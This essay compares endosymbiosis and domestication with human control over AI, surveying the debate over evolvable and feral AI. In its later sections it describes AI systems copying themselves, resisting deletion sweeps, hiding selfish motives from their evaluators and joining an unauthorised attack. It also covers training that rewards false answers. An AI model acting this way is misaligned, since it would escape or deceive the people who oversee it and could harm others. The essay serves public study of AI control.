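This difference helps explain why genes moved mainly from the bacteria to the host's nucleus. The transfer also gave the nucleus more control over the mitochondria. A mutation in a mitochondrion's own DNA at first affects only that mitochondrion, whereas a mutation in a nuclear gene can change all the mitochondria in the cell at once.

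The bacteria also lived in many small populations, one in each line of host cells, and had little opportunity to exchange genes. As a result, chance often shaped their evolution more than selection did, as in *Buchnera*. Host genes belonged to a much larger population that reproduced sexually, so selection could improve them more effectively than the bacteria's genes in any conflict over how fast the bacteria multiplied.

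The host eventually controlled most of the bacterium's reproduction. Free-living bacteria divide using a ring of protein that they make themselves. Animal mitochondria have lost that protein, and the cell pinches them in two with a different one, encoded by a nuclear gene. Another nuclear gene encodes the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA. The cell also breaks down many mitochondria that stop working properly. But the host's control is incomplete. In yeast, some defective mitochondrial genomes replicate faster than normal ones and spread, even though they leave the cell unable to respire.

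Among yeast's nuclear genes that have recognisable relatives in bacteria or archaea, more resemble bacterial genes than archaeal ones. Some came from the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which lost its autonomy even though these genes survived in the nucleus. So a partner can supply much of the genetic information that runs the combined organism and still lose control of it.

### Whether the captive partner benefits

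It may not be clear whether a subordinate partner gains from the arrangement. Biologists have often described the origin of mitochondria as a mutualism, in which both sides benefit. In *Endosymbiosis: The Feeling Is Not Mutual* (2017), Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argued that biologists had mostly assumed the benefit to the captive, and that many such unions look more like exploitation or a continuing struggle for power. Garcia and Gerardo had already pointed out in *The symbiont side of symbiosis* (2014) that nobody knew whether most microbial partners benefited, because few researchers had checked.

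One test is whether the captive reproduces faster inside the host than outside. Nobody can run this test on mitochondria, but some algae can live inside or outside a host. The single-celled pond organism *Paramecium bursaria* can hold about 700 cells of the green alga *Chlorella* (Asari and Kodama, 2026, *Mitochondrial density and cell area changes in the ciliate Paramecium bursaria*). The algae supply sugar and oxygen, and the host supplies nitrogen and carbon dioxide.

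In *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis* (2016), Chris Lowe and colleagues compared how fast hosts and their algae grew alone and together under different amounts of light. In the dark, hosts with algae grew more slowly than hosts without them, but in bright light the algae were a great advantage. The algae grew faster alone at every light level. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019), a later review by several of the same researchers, summarises these results.

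The number of algae per host also varied in a way that suited the host. It was highest in dim light and lower both in the dark, where algae make no sugar, and in bright light, where a few can make plenty. In a mathematical model, these numbers gave the host the most carbon for the nitrogen it gave up. The captive algae seemed more deprived of nitrogen than free-living ones.

Hosts control the number of algae partly by eating them. *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival* reports that *Paramecium* continuously digests some of its algae, even when it has other food and the algae are supplying sugar. It digests more of them in the dark and when other food runs out.

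Corals also keep algae, and take about 95 per cent of what the algae make by photosynthesis. Sørensen and colleagues report that the algae's doubling time is about three days outside a coral and between 70 and 100 days inside. In 70 days of uninterrupted growth, one free-living cell would become about ten million, and one cell inside a coral would become two.

The main reply to the exploitation argument is that no alga grows without interruption in the sea, whereas laboratory cultures have plenty of nutrients and no predators or viruses. An alga inside a host may escape some of the dangers of the sea, and *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* notes that it benefits indirectly if captivity is its only chance of surviving a harsh environment.

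Exploitation can also turn into mutual benefit. Sørensen and colleagues describe a model by Richard Law and Ulf Dieckmann in which free-living algae must spend resources to avoid capture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alga leaves ten descendants where there are no hosts, five where it has to defend itself against them, and six inside one. It does better in captivity than outside, but worse than if hosts did not exist. Selection can favour algae that stay inside and pass from parent host to offspring, after which escape becomes even harder.

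So whether the captive benefits depends on what we compare its situation with. Similarly, a person whose competitors use AI may be better off using it than refusing it, yet worse off than if nobody had it.

The partner with more descendants is not necessarily the one in control. *Getting Back to Nature* points out that domesticated animals and plants make up a rapidly growing share of life on Earth. Chickens outnumber every other kind of bird, but few have much control over how they live.

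### When the smaller partner exploits the host

The host does not always end up in control. The bacterium *Wolbachia* lives inside the cells of many insects and passes to their offspring through eggs. In some species, the sperm of an infected male kills the embryo unless the egg carries the same bacterium. Uninfected females therefore lose offspring, and the bacterium can spread without benefiting its host. *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum* (Hoffmann and Cooper, 2024) warns against assuming that such manipulation always harms the host. It adds that new endosymbionts tend to be parasites, but that inheritance from parent to offspring favours cooperation because the bacterium then needs its host to reproduce.

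Many of the bacteria that help their hosts today may have begun as parasites. Sørensen and colleagues cite a study of the ancestry of 42 beneficial bacterial partners, which inferred that 32 began as parasites and nine as mutualists.

Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modelled what happens once neither partner can live alone. In their model, the smaller partner usually ends up exploiting the larger one. This is most likely when each host contains many symbionts, when the symbionts reproduce or mutate quickly, and when they can move between hosts. In the simplest version, selection acts on the symbionts as if they lived in a single population of size

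*K* + 2*Nm*

where *K* is the number of symbionts in each host, *N* is the number of hosts and *m* is the chance that a host takes in an outside symbiont in each generation.

Suppose there are a million hosts, each holding 100 symbionts, and each selfish mutation gives a symbiont a 0.1 per cent advantage over others in the same host. If symbionts never move between hosts, the relevant population is 100, and chance nearly cancels the advantage. Selfish variants end up at about 55 per cent of the places in the genome where they can occur, compared with 50 per cent if they had no advantage. If one host in a hundred takes in a symbiont from outside each generation, the relevant population rises to 20,100, and selfish variants take over almost completely.

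Mitochondria seldom move between hosts, so they can usually prosper only if their hosts do. Lynch and colleagues conclude that a host can enslave its symbiont only under a narrow combination of conditions. Even when symbionts are strictly inherited, selection for cooperation is weak if there are too few hosts.

AI models have some of the features that help a symbiont exploit its host. New versions replace old ones within months, and companies can copy a model to millions of users at once instead of passing it from parent to child. The comparison is loose, because the theory is about partners that cannot live apart and symbionts that reproduce. But it is a reason not to assume that humans, who are in the host's position, will stay in control.

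### What protects a partner

The ability to live alone gives a partner some protection. Many single-celled hosts keep algae that can also multiply outside the host. *Taming the perils of photosynthesis by eukaryotes* reports no known case of such an alga transferring genes to the host's genome or importing proteins encoded by the host's nucleus. But this ability protects the species, which keeps some free members, better than it protects an individual alga, which may be unable to leave its host.

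Being able to choose its partners also helps a host gain control. The bobtail squid uses glowing bacteria as camouflage at night, and it screens out other bacteria before they reach the organ that houses the glowing ones. Other hosts punish partners that take too much. Yucca plants depend on moths whose caterpillars eat some of their seeds, and a plant often drops flowers in which moths have laid too many eggs.

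Toby Kiers, Robert Rousseau, Stuart West and R. Ford Denison tested directly whether a host punishes partners that stop cooperating in *Host Sanctions and the Legume–Rhizobium Mutualism* (2003). Soybean roots house bacteria called rhizobia in small swellings called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. One plant usually hosts several lineages of bacteria, so a lineage that stopped supplying nitrogen could save energy and still benefit from a plant the others kept healthy.

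Researchers stopped bacteria from supplying nitrogen to their host plants by replacing the air around them with argon and oxygen, which left them no nitrogen to convert. They did this to whole plants, to half of a root system and to single nodules. In each case, the bacteria that supplied no nitrogen reproduced about half as much as the others. All the bacteria belonged to the same normally cooperative strain, so genetic differences could not explain the result. The plants seemed to limit the reproduction of the bacteria that supplied no nitrogen by giving them less oxygen.

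If the penalty halves a bacterium's reproduction, the bacterium gains by stopping nitrogen fixation only if the energy it saves would otherwise more than double its reproduction. If the saving raised reproduction by only 30 per cent, the bacterium would reproduce 0.65 times as much as a cooperative one (1.3 × 0.5). But the penalty falls on a whole nodule, so a bacterium that shares a nodule with cooperators may partly escape it.

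A soybean can punish a failing nodule because it has others and can detect which ones are failing. A company that uses AI has similar power over its supplier as long as it can switch to another and can tell good work from bad. A mitochondrion has no other cell to go to, and a person whose employer, bank and doctor all relied on one AI system might find it almost as hard to find an alternative.

### Whether having created AI protects people

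People made AI, whereas the archaeon did not make the bacterium it took in, but Rainey argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that having created AI "would confer no protection". If people and AI became one unit of selection, by whatever route, selection would favour the arrangement that made the unit most successful, regardless of where its parts came from. The part best placed to coordinate reproduction and the flow of information would take control, and that part could be the AI. People might become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria are.

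This conclusion depends on the combination reproducing as a unit, which no combination of people and AI yet does. But a weaker version of the argument does not need this condition. Making something gives its maker lasting control only if the maker can still direct, replace or stop it.

Rainey's argument also leaves out the advantage of a good starting position. Even if the partners' origins didn't matter, it mattered a great deal that the bacterium ended up inside the archaeon. People are now in a position more like the host's. They own the computers that AI models run on, decide which models to train, and can delete them.

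| Partner | Who controls its copying? | Can it live alone? | Can the other side do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion | Mostly the cell | No | Almost never |
| *Chlorella* in *Paramecium* | Mostly the host | Usually | Often |
| Rhizobia in a soybean | The plant limits how much they multiply | Yes | Yes, if the soil has enough nitrogen |
| Dairy cow | The farmer | Sometimes; feral herds exist | Yes, the farmer can replace her |
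| AI model in 2026 | Mostly the people who have its files | No; people supply its electricity and chips | Mostly, with disruption |

### Domesticated AI

The dairy cow is probably the closest match to today's AI models. Boudry and Friederich develop this comparison at length in *The Selfish Machine?*, a response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would make AI systems selfish. AI systems vary, later ones inherit traits from earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Hendrycks considers this enough for natural selection, which usually produces selfish organisms.

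Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions, but many dogs are meek and obedient because breeders stopped aggressive ones from reproducing. The outcome depends on who chooses the parents. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has regained that control. By this standard AI models are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

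Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that feral AI could be a grave danger. Such systems would copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and compete for money and computing time.

They also consider an AI system that directs its own evolution. Because it would choose its successors with foresight, they see no reason to expect it to breed for selfishness as natural selection does. That may be right, but people would still have lost control of AI's reproduction, just as they would if natural selection had taken over. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, has begun to model this case. The mathematics differs from that of ordinary evolution because mutations in DNA are random, while an AI that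 designs its descendants changes them in a chosen direction.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, was published in PNAS in April 2026. Szathmáry had earlier co-written *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. According to The Living Library's summary, the paper is about AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments that nobody controls.

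That July, PNAS published a commentary by Boudry, along with a reply. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives a longer version of the criticism. Both sides think ecosystem scenarios would be dangerous, but they disagree about how safe breeding is and how close AI has come to escaping it.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give Tierra as one example of an ecosystem. It is a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved there without anyone designing them. The three researchers think some current methods are moving in this direction. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, AI agents rewrite their own code, and those that do well on tests become parents of new agents. Boudry objects that this is a breeding programme, because people chose the tests.

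Breeding AI may be less safe for people than breeding animals. Farmers have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Companies breed AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, such selection makes AI systems better able to deceive people and escape their control. The systems could do harm without matching human intelligence, just as the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects without having a brain.

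Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that ability does not create a desire to escape. It is weaker evidence about AI models that can write software, make plans and persuade people, because these abilities would help a model escape if something else in its training led it to try.

They also disagree about what happens when many people do the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose files are public, and some will select for models that hold users' attention, get past filters or attack computers. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to medieval crops and dog breeds, which thousands of people bred without a central plan. Breeders want different things, so their choices may be less likely to converge on one dangerous type. People may still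 breed harmful AI, but the harm would come from what those people want.

### Selection for something nobody wanted

Breeders can also get results that none of them wanted. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated markets in which 20 AI agents answered arithmetic questions. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it with an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions.

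In one market, agents started with 1,000 units of money, earned 100 for each answer, whether right or wrong, and paid one unit for every token (a fragment of text) they produced. At first they used about 309 tokens per question, so the average agent lost 209 units a round and would run out of money in about five rounds. After 25 rounds, average use fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. The surviving instructions discouraged agents from showing their working, which the model needed to do to get the sums right.

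In another market, where tokens were free but each wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy did not fall, so selection caused the collapse in the first market. The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming.

The experiment gives both sides some support. People had complete control over which agents reproduced and still got agents that were useless at arithmetic, because the price left out something that mattered. But a different price produced good agents, and real customers who checked the answers would soon have stopped paying for the useless ones. Domestication works for the traits that people check, but not reliably for other traits.

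### If control is imperfect

An incomplete attempt to stop AI systems from copying themselves could make them harder to stop. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading on the internet, and one has a trick for avoiding deletion that its own copies inherit. A security sweep deletes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies, leaving about 1,000 of them and the one resistant copy. If the survivors multiply back to a million, a second such sweep leaves about 1,000 of each kind. After a third sweep, nearly all the survivors are resistant. The researchers therefore think people must keep complete, central control of AI's reproduction.

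Boudry expects feral AI to appear eventually, by accident or through malice, but does not expect a catastrophe. Antivirus companies have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning permanently, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Boudry mentions one exception, the large animals that early humans, a much more intelligent species, helped to wipe out. This exception closely resembles what worries people about AI, but Boudry argues that feral AI would face well-behaved AI working for people, a defence that mammoths did not have. How well this defence worked would depend on how well people controlled the AI protecting them.

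Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can also fail because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes it hard to test for rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing a failure, but a service with 100 million uses a day would have about 100 failures daily.

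In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that judging AI by its appearance and behaviour carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a bad dog can hurt far fewer people than a bad AI released in millions of copies in a day. A dog is also unlikely to know when a breeder is assessing its temperament. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a selfish AI might hide its motives if it understood how people were selecting it, but they object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain.

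Boudry also doubts that language models deceive in the biological sense. Moths evolved camouflage because better-camouflaged moths left more offspring, whereas a released model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This is less true during training, when developers strengthen whatever behaviour gets good ratings. If a false answer gets a good rating from a person or program, training can reinforce it even if the model has no interest in its own survival.

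Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near, citing tests in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes without explicit instructions and sometimes by exploiting weaknesses in computers. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but they worry that self-copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They argue that governments should not wait for certainty because the possible harm is so great.

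Boudry finds this appeal to precaution too general, because avoiding a technology can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, led to more deaths from air pollution. But the two sides disagree less about policy than about theory, since both support a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves.

A ban requires a way to tell which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties: whether a system can start new copies of itself, whether it can change its memories, tools or code, whether these persist in later versions, whether something selects among the versions, and whether the system has access to outside resources such as websites or cloud computers.

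Developers of powerful agents would also have to keep records of each system's ancestry. They could not release agents that obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and they would have to show in advance that they could shut the agents down. Rana and Singh call these thresholds, but they give no numbers and don't say how many of the five properties should trigger restrictions. The number matters because an ordinary coding assistant may already have a memory, tools and internet access. The most important property to watch is the ability to start new copies without permission, because without it people still decide which agents are copied.

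### Who controls AI's reproduction now

People still decide which AI models to train and release, but AI does a growing share of the work that leads to those decisions. People could remain in control even if AI proposed most of the changes to the next model, provided they chose which changes to keep and could judge them well. A dog breeder similarly chooses which dogs will be parents without designing the puppies.

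AI is becoming better than people at some of that judging. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task. AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that it was about a quarter as efficient as the best experts then.

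Choosing a good experiment is a narrower task than deciding whether to train or release a model. But managers who decide on training and release increasingly have to rely on evidence that AI has helped gather and interpret. They could keep the final say but lose the ability to notice that something was wrong. Human control over AI systems already running is also incomplete, as the independent evaluator METR showed in its August 2026 report on agents that had joined an unauthorised attack on another company.

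In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would give people time to look for faults that the stronger model might pass on to its successor. How much this helped would depend on whether they could find them. A company that waited alone would fall behind its rivals, so Amodei wants a law. He also wants outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules in their own favour.

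Once the public had downloaded a model's files, a waiting period would not recall them. Central control over every model would be more thorough, but whoever exercised it would have enormous power, and everyone else would need some way to control them.

Control over AI's reproduction is also less useful to people who can't do without the AI. Some strains of *Paramecium* can no longer live without their algae, though the algae can live without them. The host can still digest some of its algae, but it would die if it got rid of them all. A government would be in much the same position if it had the legal power to delete an AI model but needed that model to keep the electricity on.
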